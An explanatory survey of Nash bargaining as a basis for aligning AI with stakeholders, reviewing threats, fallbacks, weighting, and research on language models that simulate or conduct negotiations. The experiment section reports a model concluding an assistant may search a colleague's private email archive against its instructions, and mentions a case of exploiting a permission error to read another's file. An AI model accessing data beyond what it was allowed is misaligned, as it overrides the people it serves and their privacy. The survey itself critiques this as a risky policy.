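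Suppose the parties are dividing 100 in money that both value equally, and each gets nothing if they fail to agree. They split it 50–50. Now suppose the first party can threaten something that would cost it 10 and the other party 40. If *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the two fallbacks, the first party receives

(100 + *d*₁ − *d*₂)/2 = (100 − 10 + 40)/2 = 65.

In this setting, a party gains from making a threat whenever carrying it out would hurt the other side more than it would hurt that party. The model requires binding commitments because, once the talks had failed, the first party would rather keep its 10 than carry out the threat.

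The same arithmetic affects the choice of a standard. Suppose the school threatens to block every AI tool on its network unless the others agree, which would leave the school worse off by 5 and the pupils by 40. The product is now 150,000 for A, 125,125 for B and 73,500 for C, so Nash's rule picks A. The pupils' gains under A and B were 10 and 25. Measured from the threatened loss, they are 50 and 65, so moving from B to A now reduces the pupils' gain by a smaller proportion.

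Power can shape an imagined agreement even if nobody makes a threat. Chater and colleagues describe a gangster and his sidekick approaching a restaurant table. The gangster heads for the best seat and the sidekick for the worst, because both know how a negotiation would end. A chief executive and a new employee may do the same. The chief executive can give up her advantage by moving towards a middling seat, but the employee would commit a gaffe if he took one. Two good friends would probably both choose seats with a partial view.

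The theory predicts all these outcomes, which is a strength in a theory of psychology. But an AI system that accurately predicted agreements would also give the gangster the best seat, whether or not that is just.

The alignment proposal excludes coerced agreements, so a designer has to distinguish threats from ordinary refusals. A school that declines to buy a tutor is withholding a benefit, whereas one that blocks tools its pupils already use seems to be threatening them. The difference depends on what the pupils were entitled to beforehand, which is another judgment about the fallback. In their broader theory, Levine and colleagues also assume that people can walk away freely, and they leave other cases to future research. Pupils who must attend school can't walk away, and neither can most people whose employer or government has chosen an AI system for them.

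### Who belongs on the list

According to the alignment proposal, everyone a decision might affect would ideally meet and negotiate. It is often unclear who that includes. Levine and colleagues ask whether children get a say when their parents decide who will collect them from school, and whether other countries get a say in one country's policy on carbon emissions. They leave open how people answer such questions.

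Chater and colleagues suggest that people decide who is a party as part of the bargain, much as a business contract names the firms that sign it. If one diner suggests going to a film, a waiter clearing the table knows he isn't invited. But people cannot always opt out. In a Yorkshire fishing village, anyone could claim a pile of driftwood by placing two stones on it. A villager who said he wasn't part of the arrangement would still have had no right to take the wood.

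This answer works for people who already share a table or a village. The people an AI system affects may not know of each other, so somebody first has to list the parties, and that choice can decide the outcome. The school might argue that parents speak for their children, so only the school and the parents need to bargain. The product is then 2,800 for A, 1,750 for B and 900 for C, so Nash's rule picks A, the option the pupils like least.

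### Dividing and weighting groups

Even with everyone on the list, the designer has to decide how many parties they make up. Suppose the head teacher, the teachers and the governors each count as a party, and each gains what the school gained before. The school's gain now appears three times in the product:

- A: 70 × 70 × 70 × 10 × 40 = 137.2 million
- B: 50 × 50 × 50 × 25 × 35 = 109.4 million
- C: 30 × 30 × 30 × 30 × 30 = 24.3 million

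The choice moves from B to A, although nobody's interests have changed. Counting the school three times gives it three times the weight. So if an organization can list its departments as separate parties, it can easily get more of what it wants.

Counting every person once also requires decisions about what counts as a party. Suppose the school has 40 staff, 600 pupils and 900 parents, and each person gains as much as their group did in the original example. Nash's rule then picks B, but it picks C if the 900 parents live in 450 households and each household counts as one party.

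To stop groups from gaining by splitting, a designer can give each group a fixed total weight, divided among its members. If the head, the teachers and the governors each have a weight of one-third, the result is B again. But the designer still has to choose each group's total. For systems that use stored weights instead of a full negotiation, Levine and colleagues suggest that weighting everyone's welfare equally might be a reasonable default, and that other weights could suit a system's particular function. Equal weight per person would give the 600 pupils 15 times as much total influence as the 40 staff, while equal weight per group would give pupils and staff the same total influence.

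Treating a large group as one party also hides disagreement within it. The pupils' gain of 25 under B could be an average in which nine-tenths of them gain 29 and the rest lose 11, perhaps because a weekly report would get them into trouble at home. If the pupils who lose were a separate party, they would reject B. Averaging also requires comparing utilities between pupils, which Nash's rule otherwise avoids.

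A group's spokesperson could sincerely report a preference that no member has. Chater and colleagues describe students who plan to drink heavily, although each dislikes binge drinking, because each believes that the others enjoy it and would disapprove of anyone who abstained. A designer should therefore ask members privately.

### Parties that no standard helps

Nash's rule doesn't allow any party to end up below its fallback, so every party has a veto. Suppose the list includes a local tutoring firm that would lose 5 under any of the three standards because families would stop paying for lessons. The rule then rejects all three standards, and the school goes without a tutor even though the firm's loss would be small. The longer the list, the more likely it is to include a party that would lose under every standard.

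The school could compensate the firm, if the parties allow payments. The designer could also leave the firm out of the bargain on the grounds that no business is entitled to its customers. That requires judging which losses matter, and the same designer might want to keep the veto for deaf pupils who would lose a teacher and get a tutor that works only by speech. Finally, the designer could drop the veto and accept small losses for some parties, but then the bargain would no longer promise to benefit everyone.

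Software that applies the rule has to check that no party loses before it multiplies the gains. Two losses multiply to a positive number, so gains of 70, −10 and −20 give a product of 14,000, and a program without this check could choose a standard that harms two parties.

### Subgroups that could leave together

So far, we have assumed that nobody gets anything unless everyone agrees. But some parties may be able to do better by making a separate deal. Game theorists call the set of agreements from which no subgroup would want to break away the *core*.

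Suppose the school and the parents could buy a different tutor without the pupils' consent, which would give the school a gain of 60 and the parents a gain of 38. Both prefer this to B and to C, so only A would keep them in the agreement. Suppose also that the parents and pupils could subscribe to a private service, which would give the parents a gain of 42 and the pupils a gain of 20. Both prefer that to A. Whichever standard the three parties choose, two of them would rather leave, so the core is empty. It remains empty even if the parties can choose a lottery over the three standards.

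Even when the core is not empty, it can leave some parties with nothing. Suppose 1,000 people each own a left shoe, 1,001 people each own a right shoe, and a pair is worth €10. The only agreement in the core gives €10 to each owner of a left shoe and nothing to the owners of right shoes, because there is always a spare right shoe whose owner would accept less. A company that controls the only good AI system would have a similar advantage over many small groups of interchangeable customers.

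A designer who wants an agreement to last should therefore find out which subgroups could leave it. If some could, choosing the agreement with the largest product will not stop them from leaving, and choosing one they would all accept may mean favoring whichever party is scarce.

### Those who cannot bargain

Animals and future people can't offer the other parties anything, threaten them, or walk away. Levine and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with infants, who have almost no bargaining power. They attribute parents' sense of duty to natural selection rather than to agreement.

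Lloyd raised the cases of animals and future people in his 2026 commentary, and Levine and colleagues discuss possible extensions of the theory in their reply to all the commentaries. In their original article, they had offered several partial explanations of why people feel obligations to those who cannot bargain with them. People may extend a habit too far, like a shopkeeper who treats a passing tourist as politely as a regular customer. They may want others to see them as kind, or they may reason about what people would agree to behind a "veil of ignorance", the philosopher John Rawls's term for choosing principles without knowing one's own place in society.

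Habit and reputation may explain why people care about animals, but they give a developer no reason to include animals in a bargain. The veil of ignorance could provide one, depending on what the people behind it know. The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that only rational beings can negotiate a contract. If the negotiators know they will be human, they have no selfish reason to accept limits for the sake of animals. The advocacy group Animal Ethics objects to the assumption that the contract can protect only those who write it.

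Nash's formula does not depend on that assumption, because it requires only each party's gains, even if the party cannot take part. A designer could count the school's next three intakes of pupils as separate parties, each with the same gains as the present pupils. The product of the gains is then 729 million for C and 684 million for B, so the formula selects C. But future pupils have no bargaining power to make the others include them, so the reason for including them has to come from outside the bargain.

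The fallback for future people can also be hard to define. A policy on energy or housing affects who meets whom, and so which people are born. Someone who would never have existed without the policy has no alternative life to compare with this one. A designer could instead compare how well off people would be in 2100 with and without the policy, whoever they turn out to be.

Farm animals raise a similar difficulty. Suppose the parties are choosing a standard for an AI system that manages a chicken farm. A slightly larger cage counts as a gain for the chickens if the fallback is the farm as it is now, but as a loss if the fallback is a life outside a cage.

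### What the remedies assume

One remedy is to replace the parties' actual fallbacks with fairer ones. A designer could, for instance, start all parties from an equal position. *Altruism and normative bargaining* (2026) suggests that explaining altruism may require more emphasis on bargaining under normative conditions than under actual ones. In a related proposal, Gabriel and Franklin recommend impartial deliberation for AI.

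"Equal" could mean equal utility, but that requires a common scale. Equal rights or equal access to other systems wouldn't require one, though people can still disagree about which rights matter. An idealized fallback may also produce an agreement that somebody would reject in practice. If the library's homework service is worth 30 to the pupils and the designer ignores it, Nash's rule chooses B, which leaves the pupils 5 worse off than keeping the service, so they would refuse B if they had a choice.

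Weights can protect a weak party without changing anyone's fallback, but somebody must have the authority to decide how much each party counts. Small changes in the weights can also change the outcome. In the library example where the service is worth 20, cutting the pupils' weight from 1 to 0.95 changes the choice from C back to B. Weights do nothing for a party that is missing from the list.

Fixed limits can protect people the designer has left out. Levine and colleagues propose that no user should be able to direct a personal AI system to harm others severely or permanently. This limit assumes the designer can identify such harms in advance, and it gives outsiders no share of the benefits.

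Trustees can speak for those who cannot speak for themselves, provided they understand the interests they represent and have no competing interests of their own. In this example, parents prefer A and the pupils prefer C, so parents have a competing interest even though they are an obvious choice to represent the pupils. Rawls suggested that the people behind his veil of ignorance might represent family lines. If those people cared about their descendants, this would give a voice to future people but not to animals.

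The designer also has to decide how much power a trustee has. If the fallback is that the chickens live uncaged, a trustee with a full veto would block every standard that cages them. Without a veto, the trustee could only ask the other parties to take the chickens into account.

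## How have language models been used to simulate the bargain?

Language models may be able to supply some of the information about preferences that Nash's rule needs. They can read a description of a case, infer what each person probably wants, and reason about what everyone would accept. Researchers have prompted models to do this, worked out how to train them on the separate preferences of several parties, and had copies of a model negotiate with each other.

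### An early proposal

In *A proposal for importing society's values*, Leike (2023) suggested a four-step plan for training language models to imitate a mini-public, a small group of randomly chosen citizens who study a question, discuss it and reach a decision. Leike, who worked at OpenAI at the time, pointed out that a real mini-public costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, while a developer may face millions of small questions about values. Citizens could write the principles for a chatbot, for instance, but could not judge every training example against them.

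1. Collect questions on which reasonable people disagree, such as how a chatbot should answer someone who asks about abortion.
2. Pay people from varied backgrounds to discuss these questions, with AI assistants to look up facts, and record what they say. Each participant also writes a page or two about the experiences that shaped their views.
3. Train a model to imitate each participant, given that person's background.
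4. For a new question, let copies of the model with different backgrounds deliberate, then combine their answers.

Leike estimated that a cheap OpenAI model could produce text for about 1/200 of what a very fast typist on the US minimum wage would cost, so $1 would buy a discussion that would take people tens of hours. He imagined a button beside each ChatGPT answer that users could press if they objected to it. This would start a simulated mini-public, and human reviewers could examine the case if the verdict went against the answer.

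For the fourth step, Leike considered ordinary voting, voting that gives more influence to people who care more about an issue, and debate that continues until the participants find a compromise. Such a debate is close to virtual bargaining. Leike noted that a developer could make the simulated participants more willing to compromise than real people are, but that they would then represent those people less faithfully. He also warned that the outcome depends heavily on how the answers are combined, and that nobody is clearly to blame when a simulated group decides badly.

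Others have tried parts of this plan, though not necessarily because of Leike's post. CIP's *Alignment Assemblies* describes consultations in which the Collective Intelligence Project, working with OpenAI and Anthropic, asked the public for its views directly instead of simulating them. *Democratic AI constitution round robin debate and synthesis*, an experiment on an online forum, had models debate a constitution for AI on behalf of liberals, environmentalists and other groups. Each model received a short description of its group's values, much less information than the recorded discussions Leike had in mind would provide. None of the systems described below learns to imitate individual people from recordings of their deliberations either.

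Leike wanted to use an approximation that takes few resources for minor decisions, while people still made the important ones. Lazar and Manuali (2024) similarly argue in *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* that language models should not be used in formal democratic decision-making.

### From real negotiation to stored rules

Levine and colleagues also start from the effort that a real negotiation between everyone affected would take. Their 2025 proposal, published in the proceedings of the IASEAI conference on safe and ethical AI in July 2026, describes substitutes that take less effort. A system can simulate the negotiation or reuse an earlier result. It can also settle many cases at once, through a general rule or a set of weights for different people's welfare. Combining these two ways of saving effort gives a grid of nine methods.

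| What the agreement covers | Real people negotiate | A model simulates the agreement | The system reuses an earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One case | Those affected meet and negotiate | Virtual bargaining | Precedent from a similar case |
| Weights for each person's welfare | A public body negotiates the weights | The model infers what weights an action would imply | Stored weights |
| A rule for many cases | A legislature negotiates the rule | Universalization: what if everyone acted this way? | Stored rule |

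For the AI tutor, the top left of the grid would be a meeting about one pupil's message, and the bottom right would be a fixed rule such as "never pass on private remarks". Levine and colleagues think ordinary training already uses the top right, because a model that learns from judged examples will treat a new case like the most similar old one.

The methods are meant to work together. When a stored rule doesn't fit a case, as with the town's noise ban on New Year's Eve, a system can return to a fuller simulation and then store a better rule.

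### Weighing effort against accuracy

A system with nine methods needs a way to choose between them. Levine and colleagues propose choosing the method *m* that maximizes

E[Δ*u*₁(*x*ₘ) × Δ*u*₂(*x*ₘ) × … × Δ*u*ₙ(*x*ₘ) − *C*(*m*, *x*ₘ)].

Here *x*ₘ is the arrangement the method reaches, Δ*u* is a party's gain from it, and *C* is a penalty for the computation, storing a rule and asking people for information that the method requires. E means an average over everything the system is unsure about, especially what the parties want. The objective is therefore the expected Nash product minus *C*. A simulation is worth running if it raises the expected product by more than it raises *C*.

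Subtracting a penalty for effort removes one of the main advantages of Nash's rule, which is that its choice doesn't depend on the units used for each party's gains. Suppose a stored rule would lead the AI tutor to standard C, whose product is 27,000, while a simulation would lead it to B, whose product is 43,750. If the penalty is 20,000 higher for the simulation than for the stored rule, the simulation isn't worth running, because it adds only 16,750. But if the analyst changes the pupils' units so that their numbers are four times as large, the simulation adds 67,000 and is worth running. Adding a fourth party that gains 2 under either standard would also make it worth running, because the simulation would then add 33,500.

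One remedy is to subtract the cost from the gains of whoever pays it before multiplying. If the simulation costs the school the equivalent of 5 units, B's product falls to 45 × 25 × 35 = 39,375, which is still more than 27,000. The result of the comparison is the same in any units.

Averaging the product of the parties' gains can also favour a method that neither party would choose. Suppose one method gives two parties nothing half the time and a gain of 100 each the other half, with both gaining together, while another always gives each of them 70. The average product is 5,000 for the first method and 4,900 for the second, so the objective favours the first if both use the same resources. But each party expects a gain of only 50 from the first method, so both would choose the second. Multiplying the parties' expected gains instead gives 2,500 for the first method and 4,900 for the second,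 which ranks the methods as the parties would.

The formula also doesn't require that nobody loses, so an arrangement that harms two parties can have a positive product and a high score. Levine and colleagues state this condition in words, by defining a contract as something that leaves each person better off. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) builds it into the calculation, which maximizes the product while requiring that each party get at least its outside option. All of these faults can be fixed, and Levine and colleagues present the formula as only one way to make their idea precise.

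### Testing four prompts

Their experiment tests the general idea without using the formula. They wrote 130 development cases based on the story of Hank, whom a rich stranger pays to interfere with his neighbour's property. In the "hard" cases, the stranger offers more than $1 million for something minor, such as replacing one flower with a plastic one. In the "easy" cases, he offers less than $20 for serious damage, such as breaking all the windows.

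After using these cases to develop their prompts, Levine and colleagues ran the main test on 240 cases about AI agents, half of them easy and half hard. The 240 cases cover far fewer separate situations, because each story appears in three versions with small changes to the harms and benefits. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash helped to write the stories and was also one of the four models that answered them, along with DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.

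Each model answered under four prompts. Levine and colleagues measured effort in tokens, the pieces of text a model produces, because price and waiting time both depend on them.

| Prompt | Tokens used | Accuracy on easy cases | Accuracy on hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer yes or no | Very few | Nearly perfect | Reasonable, but clearly lower |
| Find the most obvious rules and apply them | Few | Nearly perfect | Low |
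| Simulate a negotiation | Most | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| First choose between rules and negotiation | Between the previous two | Nearly perfect | Fairly high |

The last prompt tells the model to simulate a negotiation if the case is unusual and the stakes are at least moderate, and to apply a rule otherwise. It made the most difference to o4-mini, the smallest model. The prompt has the model estimate computing costs but not anyone's gains, so a good score does not show that a model can maximize the expected product of the gains minus the computing cost.

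In one hard case, an AI assistant needs an old work email to save a project. The email is in the private archive of Chloe, a team member who can't be reached, and the assistant knows it should not search colleagues' archives. If the project succeeds, the team, including Chloe, will share $1.2 million in bonuses and have secure jobs for two years. DeepSeek R1 refused to open the archive when it had to give a one-word answer and when it followed rules. When it simulated a negotiation, it concluded that Chloe would consent, because the intrusion was small and she had a lot to gain. It reached the same answer when the prompt let it choose a method.

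Levine and colleagues used mutual benefit to set the correct answers, so they counted "yes" as correct. In the bargaining prompt, they also told the models to look for mutual benefit, treat the result as the moral answer, and ignore any other ideas about rights or virtue. In the rule prompt, they allowed only reasoning from the rule, though they had written the cases so that following the rule would be wrong. High accuracy with the bargaining prompt therefore shows that models can follow the method when the story gives them the facts. It doesn't show that a real Chloe would agree. Even Hank's case has no obvious human verdict, since most participants in the first human study rejected every offer.

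The cases also can't show whether a model is bargaining or simply adding up benefits and harms. In every hard case, breaking the rule does much more good than harm, and in every easy case it does more harm than good, so a model that compared the totals would give the same answers as one that looked for an agreement. The answers would differ if breaking the rule helped most people a great deal but hurt the person the rule protects. In one hard case that comes close to this, an AI research assistant can win $1 million for its director's research group by using a permission error to read a file belonging to a Dr. Chen. Dr. Chen is a collaborator in the story, but nothing in it indicates that he would get any of the money, so the "correct" answer depends on assuming that he would benefit.

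The bargaining prompt also tells the model to assume that its answer won't set a precedent, and this instruction matters more for real systems. Chloe might well accept one search of her archive to save her job. But she might still object to an assistant that searches private archives whenever it judges the stakes to be high enough, because she would never know when her messages were safe. A model that works in thousands of offices will reason in much the same way in all of them, so its answer to one case is in effect a policy. The parties should therefore be bargaining over the policy, which belongs in the bottom row of the grid.

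Levine and colleagues call the experiment an initial illustration and suggest several ways to extend it. Developers could train models on examples of good bargaining reasoning, or reward them for answers that are accurate and require little computation. In another design, several AI debaters would each represent one stakeholder, and a human committee would accept or reject the agreement they reached. The committee would provide some of the outside judgment that the experiment lacks, especially if its members included the people concerned.

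### Learning a reward for each party

A developer can train a model on what people choose instead of asking it to imagine what they want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and software learns to give each answer a score, called a reward, that predicts which answers they prefer. The developer then trains the model to produce answers with a high reward. Developers usually use a single reward for everyone, which can hide a conflict between groups.

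Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, give a simple example with three options and two equally large groups.

| Option | Reward for first group | Reward for second group | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/4 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Half the people prefer the first option in any pair and half prefer the second, so pooling everyone's comparisons gives the developer no reason to choose B over A or C, and the choice may be left to chance. If the developer instead records which group made each comparison and learns a reward for each group, Nash's rule and the egalitarian rule both pick B. Maximizing the sum of the rewards doesn't single out B, because the sum is the same for all three options.

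The method first estimates each party's reward. Many parties may have provided only a few comparisons, so Zhong and colleagues assume that all the rewards are built from a small number of common patterns, which lets one party's comparisons help to estimate the others' rewards. The method then picks one policy for everybody by applying the Nash, utilitarian or egalitarian rule to cautious estimates. For example, suppose a party's estimated reward is 30, give or take 5, under one policy and 35, give or take 20, under another. A cautious system would compare the low ends of these ranges, 25 and 15, and prefer the first policy for that party, because the estimate for the second is much less certain.

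The main results are proofs of limits on how far the chosen policy can fall short of the best one. These limits depend on the number of parties, how much structure the rewards share, and how well the comparisons cover the possible answers. The analysis also covers cyclic preferences, where a group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so no single reward can describe them. In that case, the method looks for a lottery over the options that no other option would beat in a majority of comparisons.

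This design has two advantages over asking a model to imagine the parties. The preferences come from people, and the developer has to state which rule combines them. But comparisons determine only the differences between rewards, not where zero lies. In the example, each group's worst option counts as zero, which treats that option as the group's fallback. If the first group could get 0.6 without an agreement, it would reject B, and no option would make both groups better off.

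Zhong and colleagues take the parties and their weights as given and assume that people answer honestly. Later researchers have relaxed some of these limits and confirmed others. Xiong and Singh reduced the computation needed to optimize such rules for many groups. Kleine Buening and colleagues showed that people can sometimes gain by giving false feedback, even under the cautious rule. Xiao and colleagues found that training can still push a model towards the most popular preferences, even when the model has good information about less popular ones.

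In related work, DeepMind had already trained a language model to write statements that people with different opinions could accept. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues describe it in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), and Leike named it as a first step towards his own proposal. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's new language model makes compromises*, people rated draft statements on questions such as whether to tax unhealthy food, and a second model learned to predict each person's ratings. One version of the system then wrote 16 statements and chose the one with the highest average predicted rating. This rule was utilitarian, and it did not require anyone to be better off than with no statement.

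### Training models to negotiate

Another approach is to have a separate model instance speak for each party. In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) trained a fairly small open model, Qwen3-14B, by having it negotiate with a copy of itself. They used 1,100 invented dilemmas and 25 pairs of opposing personas, such as one that wants to cut costs and one that wants the highest quality. Each negotiation ended when another model, GPT-4o-mini, judged that the two copies had agreed on a concrete plan, or after seven rounds.

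The trained copy then wrote a summary of the plan, and GPT-4o-mini scored it from 0 to 5 for "Collective Agency", the researchers' own goal for AI systems, which combines knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. A negotiation without an agreement scored 0. The software ran eight negotiations for each dilemma and made the trained copy more likely to produce the kind of dialogue that led to above-average scores.

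During training, the share of negotiations that ended in agreement rose from about 91% to 97%. Anantaprayoon and colleagues then compared the model with the original Qwen3-14B and with a version trained for Collective Agency without negotiating. A newer model, GPT-5.2, judged pairs of answers to 100 new conflicts. The table shows how often it chose the first model's answer in each comparison.

| Comparison | Resolved the conflict better | Served Collective Agency better |
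|---|---|---|
| Trained to negotiate vs. original | 63% | 62% |
| Trained without negotiating vs. original | 42% | 58% |
| Trained to negotiate vs. trained without negotiating | 73% | 51% |

The models generated text with some randomness in these tests. Without it, the negotiating model's lead over the original on resolving conflicts was smaller, at 57%.

The model became better at producing plans that another model rates as good resolutions. The score never measured what either side gained, so a higher score doesn't mean the model found a bargain. Giving every failed negotiation a score of 0 also teaches the model to agree, but a negotiator must be able to walk away to protect the person it represents from a plan worse than the fallback. Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that faster agreement may mean premature compromise. They did not test whether the improvement came from negotiating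 or just from practising on dilemmas.

The personas represent values rather than the people involved. In one test, a therapist's client confesses to a serious crime for which somebody else is in prison. One persona argues for confidentiality and the other for justice for the prisoner, but no persona represents the client or the prisoner. The model recommends persuading the client to confess to the authorities, which sounds sensible but only works if the client agrees.

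Bargaining can be simulated without conversation. *Bargaining Over Bias*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, simulates 20 stakeholders negotiating three settings of an AI system: how much disparity between groups it may show, how heavily to count harm, and how much accuracy to give up. The paper does not mention language models. It compares several procedures, including Nash bargaining, unanimity, and a new one that uses medians to narrow the options and then applies Nash's rule. Over 150 rounds, the new procedure always reached an agreement, while unanimity never did.

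The new procedure also produced a total satisfaction of 4.06, compared with 2.54 for Nash bargaining alone. But Nash's rule isn't designed to produce a high total, and a high total doesn't show that every stakeholder benefited.

### Good agreements that nobody proposes

Models that negotiate separately can also miss an agreement that all of them would accept. Ali (2026) tested this in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, using games in which one model, Qwen3-Next-80B, played three representatives. Each had to get as much as possible for its own group. One representative asked for a plan, another made a single offer, and all three voted. If anyone voted no, every group received its fallback. The table shows one of the games, with the product of gains added.

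| Plan | Proposer's group | Requesting group | Third group | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 | 0 |
| Plan requested | 51 | 58 | 60 | 2,880 |
| Plan offered | 77 | 33 | 71 | One group loses |
| Another plan | 57 | 47 | 50 | 640 |

The proposer offered the plan that would give its own group 77 points. The requesting group would have lost 9 points, so its representative voted no and everyone received the fallback. Selfishness doesn't explain the proposer's choice, because the proposer knew it needed three yes votes, and the last plan in the table would have given its group 57 points instead of 41.

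Ali repeated this in 60 games, each with two copies of the proposer. Both copies saw all the payoffs and a reminder that three votes were needed, but only one saw how many groups would gain under each plan. The copy with these counts offered a plan that helped everyone in 31 of 60 games, compared with 6 of 60 for the copy without them, a difference of about 42 percentage points (95% interval 19 to 59). Choosing at random would still have done about as well as the copy with the counts, because two of the four plans in each game helped everyone. Always offering the plan that the other representative had requested would have helped everyone in all 60 games.

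The voters made no such mistakes. Across both conditions, they approved all 37 offers that helped everyone, and each of the 83 offers that would have harmed a group was rejected by that group's representative. Voting was easy because each voter saw its own group's payoff next to its fallback. The model failed as proposer, where it had to work out how the others would vote.

In an earlier set of games, Ali let GPT-4.1 bargain under two voting rules. When the groups' interests conflicted, 15 of 24 offers passed under majority rule, and some group lost points from every one of them. Only two passed under unanimity, and both helped everyone. A veto therefore protected the weaker party but usually prevented agreement.

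The games are simple, with known payoffs, a few fixed plans and the same model in every role. A short program could have immediately found the plan with the largest product. The failure would be harder to notice in a realistic simulation, where nobody has a table of payoffs to check against. If simulated staff and a simulated manager fail to agree on a standard for their office assistant, their interests may conflict, or the model playing the manager may never have offered the staff something they had asked for. Recording the requests as well as the votes would help a developer tell which of these happened.

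## Do simulated negotiators reach the agreements that people reach?

Ali could check simulated negotiators against a table of payoffs, but checking whether a simulation resembles people requires records of what people did. Researchers have such records for laboratory bargains over money, opinion surveys and a few public deliberations. The same records can test Nash's formula, which is a very simple simulated negotiator.

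### How people bargain in the laboratory

Nydegger and Owen's *Two-Person Bargaining* (1974) tested Nash's axioms on thirty pairs of people under three sets of conditions. The agreements fitted symmetry and independence of irrelevant alternatives, but constantly violated scale invariance. To test that axiom, they had players divide chips that were worth twice as much money to one player as to the other. Scale invariance requires the same division of chips whatever the exchange rates. The players instead evened out the money, so the one with the less valuable chips got more of them. Nydegger and Owen suggest that people compare their gains with each other whenever they can.

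Simulated negotiators can reach the agreements that people reach only if they know what the other side stands to gain. In *Shared information in bargaining*, Roth and Malouf (1982) review their 1979 experiment, in which pairs of players divided lottery tickets that gave each player a chance at their own prize. Players who knew only their own prize split the tickets about equally, as Nash's bargaining theory predicts. When both players knew both prizes, the agreements shifted towards equal expected winnings.

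*On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining* (Navarro and Veszteg, 2020) reports a larger test with 210 participants, nearly all students, in Paris and Tokyo. Each player owned an imaginary chicken farm, and each pair had five minutes to divide 150 hens, whose eggs earned real money. The players could chat, make and withdraw offers, or walk out. *Efficiency versus Equality in Bargaining* (Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen, 2018) points out that bargaining without fixed turns leaves neither side in a weaker strategic position, which suits a theory that assumes equal skill. Navarro and Veszteg ran 12 versions of the task, varying how many eggs each hen laid, whether high earnings were taxed, and how many hens each player kept if the talks failed.

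About 86% of pairs reached an agreement, and nearly all the agreements divided all the hens. When the two farms were identical, 94 of 105 pairs split the hens equally. In another version, one farm's hens laid twice as many eggs as the other's, and each player would get 30 hens if they failed to agree. Nash's rule still gives each player 75 hens, but the most common agreement gave 50 to the more productive farm and 100 to the other, so that both players earned the same.

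The table compares five rules with all the agreements. Several rules sometimes pick the same division, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Rule | Agreements that matched it exactly | Average distance from the actual agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Equal money | 45.5% | 20.6 |
| Equal money, but nobody below their fallback | 43.0% | 11.7 |
| Nash | 27.7% | 17.3 |
| Equal gains above the fallback | 24.4% | 15.2 |
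| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 12.7% | 17.3 |

The equal-money rule predicted the exact outcome most often, but its errors were often large, so Nash's rule came closer on average. The second rule did well on both measures. It splits the money equally unless that would leave one player below their fallback, in which case that player gets exactly the fallback and the other gets the rest. The first player then gains nothing, so the product of gains is zero. The rule that came closest to human behaviour therefore sometimes picks an agreement with the lowest possible score under Nash's formula.

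Players also gave less weight to the fallback than the theory requires. With untaxed farms, Nash's rule gives each player their fallback plus half of the remaining hens, so an extra hen in a player's fallback should raise that player's share by half a hen. The actual increase was usually about 0.1 hens, but about 0.3 in the most unequal versions.

Some players even accepted less than their fallback, the amount they would earn without an agreement. In one version, the fallback was 180 for the first player and 30 for the second. Under Nash's rule they would get 210 and 45, but more than half of the agreements left the first player with less than 180. Equal splits were less common when the better-placed player had to give up more of their fallback. About 32% of agreements were equal when an equal split meant giving up 17% of it, 19% when it meant giving up 44%, and none when it meant giving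 up 62%.

Nash's rule can fail to predict what people agree to even when no such sacrifice is involved. Suppose one option gives the first player a 75% chance of a prize and the second player 25%, a second option reverses these chances, and a third gives each player 40%. Multiplying the two players' chances gives 0.1875, 0.1875 and 0.16, so Nash's theory excludes the third option. When experimenters offered pairs of people this kind of choice, the pairs agreed on the compromise fairly often.

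These experiments measured money, while Nash's theory is about utility. A player who dislikes being much richer than a partner gets less utility from 210 than they would if they cared only about money, so the formula might fit if it used the right utilities. An analyst would then have to measure how much each person cares about equality before predicting their agreement. An AI system that used only the payoffs in the chicken-farm task would have predicted the exact agreement about 28% of the time.

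It's unclear how much of this applies to AI standards. The parties bargaining over the AI tutor can't just divide money equally. They may be closer to Roth and Malouf's players who knew only their own prizes. They may also look for some other kind of equality, such as each side giving up one demand, which none of the five rules would predict.

### Models before and after alignment training

A language model could do better than a formula, since it has learned from a lot of text in which people haggle, take offence and give in. How well it predicts people's behaviour seems to depend on how its developer trained it. A *base model* has learned only to continue text. Developers usually turn it into a useful assistant by training it further, largely on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers call the result an *aligned* model. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira,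 Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 base models with their aligned counterparts on 10,050 decisions that people had made in games.

The bargaining game is based on Rubinstein's alternating offers, with a sum of money that loses value every round. Shapira and colleagues gave each model the rules and the conversation up to the point where a person had to accept or refuse. They recorded the probability the model assigned to each answer and correlated these probabilities with what people had done. The table shows how many comparisons each type of model won, leaving out pairs in which neither model predicted well or at least one rarely produced a valid answer.

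| Decisions predicted | Base model better | Aligned model better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over a sum, all rounds | 75 | 4 |
| Bargaining over a sum, first round only | 32 | 61 |
| Bargaining over a sum, later rounds | 82 | 4 |
| Haggling over a price | 25 | 1 |
| Games played only once | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Base models had a large advantage in bargaining. The typical difference in correlation was 0.22 for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion. The wording of the prompt made little difference. Base models won 105 of 108 comparisons across bargaining and haggling when Shapira and colleagues told the models to predict what a human would do, and they kept their lead when both types of model received identical plain text.

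Shapira and colleagues attribute the pattern to training. Raters reward fair, cooperative and sensible answers, so an aligned model learns to predict that people will behave that way. People roughly do when they play a simple game once, but after several rounds they start to punish a stingy partner or repay a generous one, and the aligned model's predictions get worse.

The human players all bargained against language models. Players in the bargaining and haggling games saw only a name such as "Alice" and did not know their opponent was a model, but two people might still treat each other differently. The models being tested predicted single decisions to accept or refuse, which is easier than predicting the terms of a whole agreement. Shapira and colleagues could test only models whose developers publish both versions, which excludes most leading commercial models.

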